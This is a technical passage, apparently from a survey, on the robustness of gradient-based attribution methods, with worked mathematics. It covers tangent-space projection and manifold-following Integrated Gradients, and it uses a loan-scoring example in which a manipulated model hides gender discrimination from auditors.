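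Suppose the data manifold is curved, and a curve $\gamma$ on it passes through $x$ with velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$. The second derivative of the score along $\gamma$ is then $v\cdot Hv + \nabla f\cdot a$. The scores on real data determine only this sum, not each term, because the acceleration can point off the manifold. The tangent space also tilts from one point to the next, so an explanation projected onto it can change even where the gradient is constant.

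The split also suggests why the Hessian penalty reduces accuracy so little. Separating the classes requires some curvature along the data, but on flat data the classification loss doesn't depend on the other three blocks, so the penalty can shrink them without affecting that loss. Srinivas and colleagues made the same argument about gradients. This explanation fits the Hessian's drop in size from 504 to 21 with no loss of accuracy, but it remains an inference because Dombrowski and colleagues measured only the size of the whole matrix.

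### Whether successful perturbations leave the data manifold

Random noise moves an input off the data manifold. With the 128-dimensional tangent space that Srinivas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, 96 percent of the noise's squared length is off-manifold on average. The noise test in the 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues therefore mostly measures how explanations respond to unrealistic changes.

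An optimised perturbation could behave differently. The closest evidence comes from attacks on predictions. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the manifold. Its experiments also produced adversarial examples on the manifold by searching over an image generator's inputs instead of over pixels. When the generators were learned from data, these examples often changed a letter's boldness or details. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) uses a similar search and a simpler method that restricts perturbations to the directions in which the data vary most.

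Attacks on explanations may leave the manifold too, but this is an inference, because Dombrowski and colleagues did not split their perturbations into tangent and off-manifold parts. An unconstrained search has far more off-manifold directions to choose from, and the data leave the curvature in those directions largely undetermined. However, an attack on an explanation has to preserve the score, whereas an attack on a prediction has to change it, so the two searches may find different directions.

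Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, come closer to a test with realistic inputs. They argue that the usual tests confuse weaknesses of the attribution method with weaknesses of the network. In their example, random changes of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and we shouldn't expect an explanation to stay the same when the prediction changes. They therefore call two inputs similar only if the inputs are close to each other and the network gives them similar scores for the predicted class. They measure a method's robustness as the average distance between its attributions for an image and for similar images.

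To produce the similar images, they trained a generative adversarial network for each original, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They tested eight attribution methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, each with a well-trained and a badly trained classifier. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers, but the order changed under older measures. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well an attribution predicts the change in score from removing features.

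The generated images look like the originals but may not lie on the data manifold. Each generator's "real" training images are about 1,500 copies of a single picture. These contain no information about how pictures vary, so training rewards closeness to the original in any direction, tangent to the manifold or not. The condition on scores is also loose. In Kiourti and colleagues' examples, the scores may differ by up to 5, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of 148, and image quality declined as the difference grew. Some of the measured changes in attributions may therefore correctly reflect a change in the model's output. The consistent ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. The measure as they define it doesn't scale attributions to a common length, so a method that produces larger numbers would tend to look less robust with any classifier.

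A more direct test would minimise Dombrowski and colleagues' loss over the inputs of a generator trained on many different images, rather than over pixels. If this search still reached the target heat maps, explanations would be fragile among realistic images too, and keeping inputs on the manifold would not protect them. If it failed where the pixel search succeeds, that would suggest the attacks depend on off-manifold perturbations, provided the generator can produce enough realistic variants of each image.

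## Projecting explanations onto the tangent space

Scores on real data determine the tangent part of a gradient and leave the rest open, so one defence against model manipulation is to discard the rest. Anders and colleagues call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation. For the gradient it is

$$\hat h(x) = P\,\nabla f(x),$$

where the projection $P$ changes from one input to the next, because the tangent space does. The idea of a gradient that exists only along the data is older. *Learning gradients on manifolds* (2010) gives algorithms for estimating such a gradient from labelled samples.

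If two models $f$ and $\tilde f$ have the same score at every point of the data manifold $M$, they also have the same slope in every tangent direction. The projected gradient depends only on these slopes. Let the columns of $U$ be $d$ perpendicular tangent vectors of length one. Then $U^\top\nabla f$ lists the slopes along these vectors, and the projected gradient is $P\nabla f = U(U^\top\nabla f)$. Both models therefore have the same projected gradient at every point of $M$, so a manipulator who preserves all scores on $M$ can't change this gradient.

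In the loan example, the tangent vectors are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0.4)/\sqrt{1.16}$. The original gradient $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ has slopes of 0.9 and $0.1/\sqrt{1.16}$ along them. The manipulated gradient $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$ has the same two slopes, since $400.1 - 0.4\times 1000 = 0.1$. Both models receive the explanation

$$(0.9,\;0.086,\;0.034).$$

Gender makes up 88 percent of this attribution, compared with 0.06 percent of the manipulated gradient, so the discrimination is visible again. But part of the attribution now goes to taxes, which the original model doesn't use.

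For input times gradient, the projection has to come before the multiplication. A woman with an income of 0.5 then gets $(-0.9,\,0.043,\,0.007)$ from either model, and the entries add up to her score of −0.85. Projecting the finished attribution instead would turn the manipulated model's $(-0.9,\,200.05,\,-200)$ into $(-0.9,\,103.5,\,41.4)$, which still hides gender.

Integrated Gradients poses a further difficulty because its path usually leaves the data manifold, and points off the manifold have no tangent space. Anders and colleagues use the tangent space at the explained input for the whole path. They report that this made the explanations more robust, but their proof doesn't cover this choice, since two models that agree on $M$ can differ in every direction at points off $M$. For LRP, they found that projecting the finished heat map worked better in practice than the version their theory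 suggests.

### Obtaining the projection

The equation of the plane gives $P$ for the loan data, but for images $P$ has to come from examples. Anders and colleagues use two methods. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they take an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fit the $d$-dimensional plane that lies closest to the image and these neighbours. If perpendicular vectors $q_1,\dots,q_d$ of length one span this plane, then

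$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^\top .$$

They chose $d = 30$ by checking how well the plane reconstructs the images. On FashionMNIST, they used 200 neighbours per image for this check. *Gradient Descent on Point Clouds and Applications in Learned Operator Correction* (2026) estimates tangent planes in much the same way, from the main directions of variation among nearby points, and proves a bound on the error. The theorem assumes that the manifold is smooth and that the data density is positive everywhere on it.

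Fitting a plane fails on CIFAR-10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours are different pictures, not slight variations of it. Anders and colleagues instead train an autoencoder and take the tangent directions from its decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each latent number. A singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V$ of this matrix sorts perpendicular directions by how strongly the image responds, and the first $d$ columns of $U$ replace the $q_i$ in the formula. These columns span the tangent space exactly if the decoder reconstructs every image perfectly and produces only realistic images. Anders and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof for real autoencoders.

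The autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors, with a separate autoencoder for each of the ten classes. The researchers call the same task for ImageNet expensive and challenging. The basic technique is still in use. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same decomposition to an image generator to measure how much of a classifier's loss gradient lies in the tangent space.

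*How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) contains a way to drop the off-manifold part without computing $P$, although its purpose is to steer image generators. A flow model turns noise gradually into an image, and its flow map $X$ takes a half-finished image to the final one. If every final image lies on $M$, all columns of the flow map's Jacobian $J$ are tangent vectors, so

$$J^\top v = J^\top P v$$

for any vector $v$. By the chain rule, $J^\top\nabla f$ is the gradient of $f(X(\cdot))$ with respect to the half-finished image. Two classifiers that agree on $M$ therefore get the same result, and nobody has to choose $d$. The result differs from $P\nabla f$, however, because $J^\top$ also stretches some tangent directions more than others. With real data, moreover, $J^\top$ only shrinks the off-manifold part and doesn't remove it, which may not be enough against weights as large as the bank's.

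### Attacks on projected explanations

Anders and colleagues manipulated image classifiers so that their heat maps showed a 42. After projection onto the tangent space, these heat maps resembled the projected maps of the original networks, but some of this resemblance would appear for any two networks. Both maps lie in the same tangent space, and a map of absolute values is strongest at the pixels where that space allows the most variation, such as the edges of a garment. A comparison with the projected maps of an unrelated network would show how much of the resemblance comes from the tangent space alone.

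An adversary who knows about the projection can try to manipulate the projected maps directly. Anders and colleagues simulated this by putting the projected explanation into the manipulation loss, with the same weight $\gamma = 4$ as before. On FashionMNIST, the projected maps still resembled the 42 much less than the unprojected maps had after the original attack. Raising the weight to $\gamma = 9$ did not change this result.

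The choice of target made the attack harder than necessary. A projected map can contain only the tangent part of a target. With 30 tangent dimensions and 784 pixels, a random target has a tangential fraction of about 0.20, which is the highest cosine similarity any projected map could reach with it. The 42 used as the target isn't random, and taking absolute values loosens the limit somewhat, but the low similarity is still partly due to the projection itself. A target inside the tangent space, such as a different deformation of the same garment, would test the defence better.

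In theory such an attack should fail too, because the projected gradient can't change while the scores on $M$ stay the same. In practice, the adversary could exploit small changes in the scores, gaps between the training images, or errors in the estimated $P$.

### Dependence on units

Suppose the bank records taxes in a unit one tenth the size, so that every tax value is ten times as large. For real applicants, taxes $= 4\,\times$ income, and the tangent direction $(0,1,0.4)$ becomes $(0,1,4)$. The original model doesn't use taxes, so its gradient is still $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$. The projected entries for income and taxes are now $0.1/17$ and $0.4/17$, or 0.006 and 0.024, so taxes appear more important than income.

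The table shows the entries for three choices of unit. The last two columns refer to the woman with an income of 0.5. Her gender entries are 0.9 and −0.9 in every row.

| Tax feature | Projected gradient: income | Projected gradient: taxes | Input times projected gradient: income | Input times projected gradient: taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 × income | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Same range as income | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
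| 4 × income | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.047 |

Anders and colleagues left taxes unscaled "for simplicity", which gives the first row. If they had scaled taxes the same way as income, they would have got the second row.

Plain gradients also depend on units, but in a more predictable way. Multiplying a feature by ten divides its derivative by ten and leaves the other gradient entries and input times gradient unchanged. After projection, changing the unit for taxes reduces the *income* entry by a factor of almost 15 and moves most of the credit in input times gradient from income to taxes.

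The data determine only the slopes along tangent directions. Here those slopes are 0.9 per unit of gender and 0.1 per unit of income when taxes rise with it. Neither depends on how the bank records taxes. Dividing the 0.1 between income and taxes requires choosing how to measure the length of a step that changes both.

Let a matrix $G$ define the squared length of a step $v$ as $v^\top G v$. The tangent vector $a$ that represents the slopes under this measure satisfies $a^\top G v = \nabla f\cdot v$ for every tangent $v$, and the solution is

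$$a = U\,(U^\top G\,U)^{-1}\,U^\top\nabla f .$$

The usual projection is the case where $G$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the tax values by ten has the same effect as multiplying the tax entry of $G$ by 100, apart from the change of unit in the answer. All these attributions contain the same information about realistic changes and differ only in how they divide it among features. The problem is milder for images because all pixels share one brightness scale.

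One could instead derive the measure of length from the model. Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024), in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, measure a step by how much it changes a network's output probabilities $p_k$, using the matrix

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{1}{p_k}\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

Lengths measured this way don't depend on units. However, with ten classes the matrix has rank nine at most, so steps in all the remaining dimensions have length zero. Tron and colleagues therefore work on surfaces they call data leaves, whose tangent directions are the gradients of the class probabilities. Despite the name, these directions come from the network rather than the data. A probability gradient is already one of these directions, so projecting it onto them leaves it unchanged, along with anything a manipulator has added to it.

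One can also skip the division and report each slope for a whole realistic change, such as "income with its tax: 0.1". This is easy for a loan but harder for images, whose tangent directions have no names. In *Local Manifold Explanations with Tangent Space Regression*, He, Wang and Mishne describe a dataset's tangent directions with a small number of interpretable features. They fit a sparse linear regression at each point and smooth the results between neighbouring points. They tested the method on synthetic data, rotated MNIST digits and two gene-expression datasets. It explains the data rather than a classifier, but its descriptions might name the directions in which one differentiates a classifier.

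### Features with only two values

The gender entry of 0.9 is less secure than it looks. Real applicants have a gender code of 1 or −1, so they don't fill the plane. They lie on two parallel lines in it, one for men and one for women, and along each line only income and taxes vary. Strictly speaking, the only tangent direction is $(0,1,0.4)$, and the projected gradient is

$$(0,\;0.086,\;0.034).$$

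The projection has removed the discrimination from the explanation, even for a model that nobody has manipulated.

Anders and colleagues avoid this because they know the equation of the plane and project onto all of it. An auditor who estimated the tangent space from nearest neighbours could easily get the line instead. Two women are at most 1.08 apart in the three features, while a woman and a man are at least 2 apart. A woman's nearest neighbours are therefore all women, unless the auditor uses more neighbours than there are women in the data.

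Projecting onto the whole plane doesn't solve the problem for nonlinear models. The gender axis lies in the plane, so if the bank adds the cubic term that sets the gender derivative to zero at both codes, the gender component of the projected gradient is also zero there.

The data do determine the difference in score between a man and a woman with the same income and taxes. It is 1.8 in every version of the model, because both inputs are realistic and the bank must preserve both scores. For categorical features, an auditor can therefore learn more from comparing two realistic inputs than from any derivative.

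### Conditions for the guarantee

The equality $P\nabla f = P\nabla\tilde f$ holds at points on the data manifold, but a photograph with camera noise lies slightly off it. If the manifold is flat and the second derivatives of $f - \tilde f$ in any direction are at most $L$ in magnitude, the two projected gradients can differ by up to $Lr$ at a distance $r$ from the manifold. Someone who manipulates the model by adding strong curvature to it can make this difference large even when $r$ is small.

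An auditor could reduce this risk by first moving the input onto the estimated manifold. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) projects altered inputs onto the manifold with a nonlinear map and projects the directions of change onto the tangent space, though its purpose is to construct realistic adversarial examples. It estimates tangent directions from vector fields that fit the global structure of the data, a method it describes as more robust than local linear fits.

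The proof also requires the explained function to have the same values on $M$ in both models. If only the class probabilities agree, the models' class scores can differ by a shift common to all classes, so the projected gradient of a single score can differ between the models. The projected gradient of the difference between two scores is still the same, because the shift cancels.

If two models agree only in their decisions, their projected gradients are not guaranteed to match. The bank could lower its gender weight from 0.9 to 0.11 and still approve every man and reject every woman, because income adds at most 0.1 to the score. Gender's share of the projected gradient would then fall from 88 to 48 percent.

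Projection can also be applied to a network's output. In *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), one kind of network predicts an angle by producing a point on a circle. Moving the point outward doesn't change the angle, so the method drops the outward part of the output gradient and keeps the part along the circle. This removes an irrelevant direction from what the attribution explains, but it doesn't further constrain the input's off-manifold directions.

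### Why alignment is not enough

Any vector projected onto the tangent space lies entirely within it, so a tangential fraction of 1 is not evidence that an attribution is related to the model. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with an explanation method that returns a random vector from the tangent space. Its output looks structured but contains no information about the classifier.

The parameter randomisation test can expose such a method by checking whether its attributions depend on the model. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the attributions before and after. A method that uses the same random vector for an image each time fails, because its map doesn't change. (With a new random vector each time, the map would change even if the network stayed the same.) Bordt and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be related to the model as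 well as to the data, and that alignment "can only be a necessary criterion". They originally called it a criterion for "meaningful" explanations. In the published 2023 version, they propose it as a criterion for "perceptually-aligned" ones, which is a claim about how attributions look to people.

Anders and colleagues observed that projected heat maps are considerably less noisy, and attributed this to the removal of off-manifold components that training leaves undetermined. That explanation is plausible, but a projected random vector would look clean too. Readers also can't tell from a rescaled projected map how much of the gradient was removed, which was about 90 percent of its squared length for the ordinary network on generated digits. Printing the tangential fraction next to the map would help.

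Later work has nevertheless used alignment as a goal in itself. *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent to search for the baseline that puts as much of the Integrated Gradients attribution as possible in the tangent space, rather than projecting the attribution. In examples from three datasets (digits, clothes and faces), the tangent space held between 0.92 and 0.95 of the attribution's squared length, compared with 0.05 to 0.24 for four common baseline choices. A high share is to be expected, because the search maximises the same quantity that the comparison uses. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and credits the method with ensuring that explanations are "meaningful to the user".

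That doesn't follow, because a free choice of baseline can produce almost any attribution. Take an input $x$ where all the derivatives are nonzero, choose any vector $a$, and set the baseline to

$$\bar x_i = x_i - \varepsilon\,\frac{a_i}{\partial f/\partial x_i}$$

with a small $\varepsilon$. The gradient hardly changes on the short path from $\bar x$ to $x$, so Integrated Gradients returns approximately $\varepsilon a$. If $a$ is a random tangent vector, the attribution is almost perfectly aligned and its pattern has nothing to do with the network. Simpson and colleagues define the baseline as a point on the data manifold, which would exclude most such choices, but they describe the search simply as gradient descent.

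Their comparison with chance also seems to contain an error. They measure the share of a vector's squared length that lies in the tangent space, which averages $d/D$ for a random vector, but they compare it with $\sqrt{d/D}$. On CIFAR-10, with 144 tangent dimensions, the chance level is about 0.05, not 0.22. This error may be the only reason they found the usual baselines far below chance on this dataset.

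Whether an explanation needs to align with the tangent space depends on what someone wants to know. For the perfect classifier in Bordt and colleagues' theorem, the projected gradient is zero on nearly half of the data, so there it leaves out the only feature the classifier uses. A technician who wants to know what happens when one of two thermometers breaks needs the off-manifold part of the gradient, because a broken thermometer produces readings that normal data never contain.

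*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) even prefers off-manifold directions. The method explains a model by perturbing its inputs. The paper shows that perturbations perpendicular to the manifold preserve the data's topology (roughly, which parts of the data cloud connect and where it has holes) better than other perturbations do. The method is meant to produce more faithful and robust explanations, but a manipulator can choose how the model responds to these perturbations. In the bank example, the manipulated model's response to a step perpendicular to the plane of real applicants would mainly reflect the artificial weights on income and taxes.

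## Integrated Gradients along paths that follow the data

Tangent-space projection works at points on the data manifold, but Integrated Gradients collects most of its gradients elsewhere. The straight line from a black baseline to a photograph passes through increasingly bright copies of the photograph. The copy at 90 percent brightness could be a real picture, but the copy at 5 percent looks like almost nothing in a normal training set. Integrated Gradients gives both copies' gradients equal weight. If the baseline is another photograph, the halfway point is the two photographs superimposed. For data on the unit circle, the midpoint of the line between two points a quarter turn apart is 0.29 from the nearest real input. A manipulator can change the model at points off the manifold without changing any prediction on real data.

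The line doesn't have to be straight. For any smooth path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input, one can define

$$\phi_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_j'(t)\,dt ,$$

and by the chain rule these numbers still add up to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$. So why not choose a path that stays on the data manifold?

The choice of path matters only if features interact. When a model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_i h_i(x_i)$, every path gives feature $i$ the same credit, $h_i(x_i) - h_i(\bar x_i)$. For the product $x_1x_2$, the credit depends on the path. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ splits it equally between the two features. If real inputs satisfy $x_2 = x_1^2$, the path along the data is $(t, t^2)$, and it gives the first feature $\int t^2\,dt = 1/3$ and the second $\int t\cdot 2t\,dt = 2/3$. The second feature gets more credit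 because it changes most when the first is already large.

### How Manifold Integrated Gradients finds its path

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder to approximate the data manifold. The decoder $g$ turns a latent vector $z$ into an image, so a curve $z(t)$ in latent space becomes a curve of images $g(z(t))$ on the surface formed by the decoder's outputs.

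To find the shortest such curve, they need to measure length in pixels. A tiny latent step $dz$ changes the image by $J\,dz$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. The squared length of that change is $dz^\top G\,dz$ with $G = J^\top J$. This matrix is the metric that the decoder induces on latent space, and a curve's length and energy are

$$L = \int_0^1 \sqrt{z'^\top G\,z'}\;dt, \qquad E = \frac12\int_0^1 z'^\top G\,z'\;dt .$$

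The squared length $L^2$ of a path is never larger than twice its energy, $2E$, and the two are equal only if the image changes at constant speed. Minimising the energy therefore gives a shortest path with evenly spaced points.

In practice, the algorithm encodes the baseline and the input, places points $z_0,\dots,z_T$ on the straight line between the two codes, and moves the inner points to reduce

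$$E \approx \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\lVert g(z_{i+1}) - g(z_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $-T\,J^\top\big(g(z_{i+1}) - 2g(z_i) + g(z_{i-1})\big)$. The paper omits the minus sign, which must be a slip, because descent with the printed sign would lengthen the path. Each step moves an image towards the average of its two neighbours, as far as the decoder's surface allows. The search runs for at most 300 rounds. The attribution is then the path integral above, with $\gamma(t) = g(z(t))$.

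Any curve through latent space decodes to images on the decoder's surface, so the shortest-path search isn't needed to keep them there. An older method, Enhanced Integrated Gradients, uses a straight latent line, and in one of Zaher and colleagues' examples the two methods give similar maps. The search picks the on-surface path with the least pixel change, which is not necessarily the most realistic one, because the shortest path can pass through latent codes that don't correspond to any photograph.

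The latent space also has far more dimensions than the photographs seem to need. It has 9,216, compared with 110,592 pixel values per image, but nearest-neighbour estimates for ImageNet photographs were below 50. The autoencoder couldn't reproduce plain black and white baselines, so the researchers added such images to its training data. A path from a black baseline to a dog still begins with images that aren't pictures of pets.

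### Results on pets and flowers

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 37 categories of pets and 102 categories of flowers. They passed every image through the autoencoder and trained the classifiers on the reconstructions. As a result, the attributions add up to the change in score for the reconstructed image, not for the original photograph.

They report two measures. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution $\phi$ when the input moves by at most a fixed distance. Infidelity is the average of

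$$\big(\xi\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x-\xi))\big)^2$$

over random perturbations $\xi$, so it is low if the attribution predicts how the score responds. Lower is better for both. Blur IG starts from a completely blurred copy of the image and sharpens it, and Smooth IG averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies.

| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
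|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blur IG | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Smooth IG | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

They also attacked the explanations with the method of Dombrowski and colleagues, which alters an image until its heat map resembles another image's. Across three networks and both datasets, the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.35 to 0.48 for Integrated Gradients, 0.52 to 0.69 for Smooth IG and 0.71 to 0.91 for Manifold IG.

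These differences are large, but the altered images were built to exploit the straight-line path that Integrated Gradients uses. Nobody searched for images that would fool the new method, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that such images may exist.

The path may not be the main reason for the improvement. Manifold IG first sends the attacked image through the autoencoder, which tends to remove small unrealistic perturbations, and this filtering would itself lower maximum sensitivity. Running ordinary Integrated Gradients on the reconstruction of the attacked image would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. I expect ordinary Integrated Gradients would recover a good part of the gain this way.

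### Paths that follow something other than the data

Several other methods also replace the straight line or change what is added up along it, but unlike Manifold IG, most of them don't use the data distribution. They also give up different axioms, the formal properties that made Integrated Gradients popular. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* lists six axioms, including completeness, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions), symmetry (interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit) and nullity (a feature the model ignores gets zero). The other two are implementation invariance and sensitivity. Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sensitivity means that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and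 their outputs differ, that feature gets some credit.

Linearity fails whenever the path depends on the model, because two models and their sum then each have a different path. Manifold IG keeps linearity because its path depends only on the autoencoder and the two endpoints. But it loses symmetry; for example, the path $(t,t^2)$ gives the two inputs of the symmetric function $x_1x_2$ different attributions.

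The tangent-aligned baselines of Simpson and colleagues change only the starting point of the straight line, so the points between the baseline and the input can be as unrealistic as before.

Guided Integrated Gradients, which Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed in 2021, first changes the features with the smallest partial derivatives. This keeps the path away from steep regions of the model, where the straight path of standard Integrated Gradients picks up noise. Zaher and colleagues warn that the resulting path can stray into regions associated with adversarial examples.

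Salek and Enguehard (2025) use geodesics but measure length with the model's derivatives, according to *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026). A step is long if it changes the model's output a lot, whether or not the step is realistic. Salek and Enguehard approximate the shortest path either on a graph of neighbouring points or by sampling.

Martino and Tschiatschek drop the baseline image. Their path runs from the input to any image for which the network gives every class equal probability. The intermediate predictions should follow the shortest path in Fisher–Rao geometry, which is a great-circle arc once each probability is replaced by its square root. With two classes, the halfway point between $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ is about $(0.85,0.15)$. To find images with these predictions, the method measures each step by its effect on the probabilities, using the same matrix as Tron and colleagues.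 Nearly all directions in pixel space then have length zero, so the method needs extra terms that favour small and smooth changes to determine the rest of each step.

Their ablation shows why those terms are needed. In an example without them, and with plain gradient steps, the predictions became much less certain while the images still looked like the original, as is typical of adversarial perturbations. Even the full method often fails to reach an image on which the network is completely undecided, so completeness holds only for the image it does reach, and only up to numerical error. This error averaged 1 percent of the change in score on ResNet-18 but 42 percent on ResNet-50. In a test of whether the size of attributions matches changes in confidence, the method beat ten others, including Manifold IG, on five of six ImageNet networks. It was less sensitive than Integrated Gradients to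 small input changes on only two of the six, and it took 5 to 22 times as long.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use neither the data nor the classifier to choose a path. They apply a singular value decomposition to the difference between image and baseline and add its components from largest to smallest, so that coarse structure appears before detail. Each partial sum is the best approximation of its rank, which doesn't make it a realistic image. For the tiny image

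$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and a black baseline, the largest component alone gives the top left pixel a value of 1.17, brighter than white. It gives the top right pixel 0.72, although both end at 1. A model that multiplies these two pixels treats them alike, but if the components enter strictly one after the other, the left pixel gets 0.28 of the credit and the right pixel 0.72. Kim and colleagues prove a form of symmetry for rotations and reflections of the whole image, and that result doesn't cover this case.

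The entropy-based proposal doesn't bend the path at all. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide each small change in the score among the features with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The weights add up to 1, so the attributions still satisfy completeness. But a feature with zero gradient still has $e^0 = 1$ in the numerator of its weight, so it gets credit. In the loan example, with $\tau = 3$ (the paper's setting for images) and an all-zero baseline, the tax feature receives 30 percent of the score in the original model, which doesn't use it, and practically all of the score in the manipulated model.

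The reported stability also needs careful interpretation. On ResNet101, the maximum sensitivity was about 8,000 times smaller than for Integrated Gradients, but this measure isn't scaled to the size of the attributions, so it shrinks when credit is spread almost evenly over many pixels. On a relative measure, the improvement was still large, at about 28-fold. However, perfectly even weights would also be very stable, and they would not show which pixels matter.

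| Method | What it keeps close to what | Main axioms lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold IG | Path to the decoder's surface | Symmetry, sensitivity |
| Tangent-aligned baseline | Finished attribution to the tangent space at the input | Linearity |
| Guided IG | Path to regions with small gradients | Linearity |
| Model-based geodesics | Path to regions where the model responds weakly | Linearity, sensitivity |
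| Fisher–Rao path | Predictions to the shortest route towards indecision | Linearity, completeness for a chosen baseline |
| Spectral path | Path to low-rank versions of the image | Symmetry |
| Entropy weighting | Weights to an even split | Nullity, linearity |

### The total is fixed, but the split is not

Manifold IG is the only method in the table whose path deliberately follows the data. Does that protect it against a manipulated model? Take the loan example with an all-zero baseline and an applicant with income $s$ and taxes $0.4s$. The straight line between them satisfies the tax equation at every point. It never leaves the plane of real applicants and is already the shortest path on it, so there is nothing for the method to correct. The original model gives income $0.1s$ and taxes 0. The manipulated model, with weights of 400.1 and −1000, gives

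$$\text{income: } 400.1\,s, \qquad \text{taxes: } -1000\times 0.4\,s = -400\,s .$$

The attributions sum to $0.1s$, as they should, and the bank's disguise still works. Since the model is linear, every other path from the same baseline gives the same attributions.

(The all-zero baseline has a gender code of 0, which no applicant has. A continuous path through real applicants only would have to lead from one woman to another, and then gender would get no credit at all.)

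The general reason is short. On a path along the manifold, the velocity $\gamma'$ is a tangent vector, so the total is

$$\sum_j \phi_j = \int_0^1 \nabla f\cdot\gamma'\,dt = \int_0^1 P\nabla f\cdot\gamma'\,dt ,$$

and the off-manifold part of the gradient drops out. For a single feature it doesn't:

$$\phi_j = \int_0^1 (P\nabla f)_j\,\gamma_j'\,dt + \int_0^1 (\nabla f - P\nabla f)_j\,\gamma_j'\,dt .$$

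The last terms sum to zero across all the features, but someone manipulating the network can make each of them arbitrarily large. In a network that nobody has manipulated, their values are whatever training happened to produce.

Zaher and colleagues write that geodesics align the integrated gradients with the manifold. I think this confuses the path's direction with the gradients along it. The direction is tangent to the manifold, but the gradients need not be, and multiplying them entry by entry with a tangent vector doesn't make them tangent. The multiplication does affect how the maps look. A pixel that never changes along the path has an attribution of zero regardless of the network, so the map gets some of the picture's structure from the path, much as input times gradient gets it from the image.

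Following the data can even give a manipulator an opening that the straight line doesn't. Suppose real inputs lie on the upper half of the unit circle, the baseline is $(-1,0)$ and the input is $(1,0)$. The original model is $f(x) = x_1$, and the manipulated one is

$$\tilde f(x) = x_1 - \tfrac32\,x_1\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1),$$

which has the same output at every real input. On the half circle its gradient is $(1 - 3x_1^2,\,-3x_1x_2)$. Along the arc, the first feature gets $\int_{-1}^{1}(1-3x_1^2)\,dx_1 = 0$, so the second gets the whole change of 2.

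| Model and path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, either path | 2 | 0 |
| Manipulated, straight line | 2 | 0 |
| Manipulated, arc | 0 | 2 |
| Either model, arc with projected gradient | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The second feature is zero at both ends, so it never changes on the straight line and can't get credit. On the arc it rises and falls again, which is enough for it to get credit. The example also contradicts the paper's claim that Manifold IG satisfies sensitivity, at least on the usual definition, because the first feature gets no credit even though it is the only one that differs between the input and baseline and the outputs differ by 2.

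### Projecting the gradient as well

The obvious fix is to replace $\nabla f$ with $P\nabla f$ at every point of the path. The path's velocity is tangent to the manifold, so the attributions keep the same sum and completeness still holds. How that sum is divided among the input features now depends only on slopes along the manifold, so two models that agree on all real inputs get the same attribution. This closes the gap in Anders and colleagues' proof for Integrated Gradients, because the path now stays on the manifold.

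In the loan example, the result is the same as for input times projected gradient, $0.086s$ for income and $0.014s$ for taxes under either model. This violates nullity, because taxes get credit even though the original model doesn't use them. On the half circle, the second feature gets a third of the credit although $f(x) = x_1$ doesn't depend on it. The split also depends on the features' units, as it does for any projected gradient.

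The decoder gives the projection as $P = JG^{-1}J^\top$, where $G$ is the same matrix that measures length. For the networks of Zaher and colleagues, $G$ has about 85 million entries at each point of the path, so one would solve the linear system approximately instead of inverting $G$. Any error in the decoder's surface then affects both the path and the projection.

One could avoid the projection by giving credit to the latent numbers instead of the pixels, using the derivatives of $f(g(z))$ along the latent path. This calculation uses only the model's outputs on the decoder's surface, so off-surface manipulation can't affect it. But to interpret the result, someone has to find out what each latent number means.

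## Explanations that remove features, and how conditioning on the data changes them

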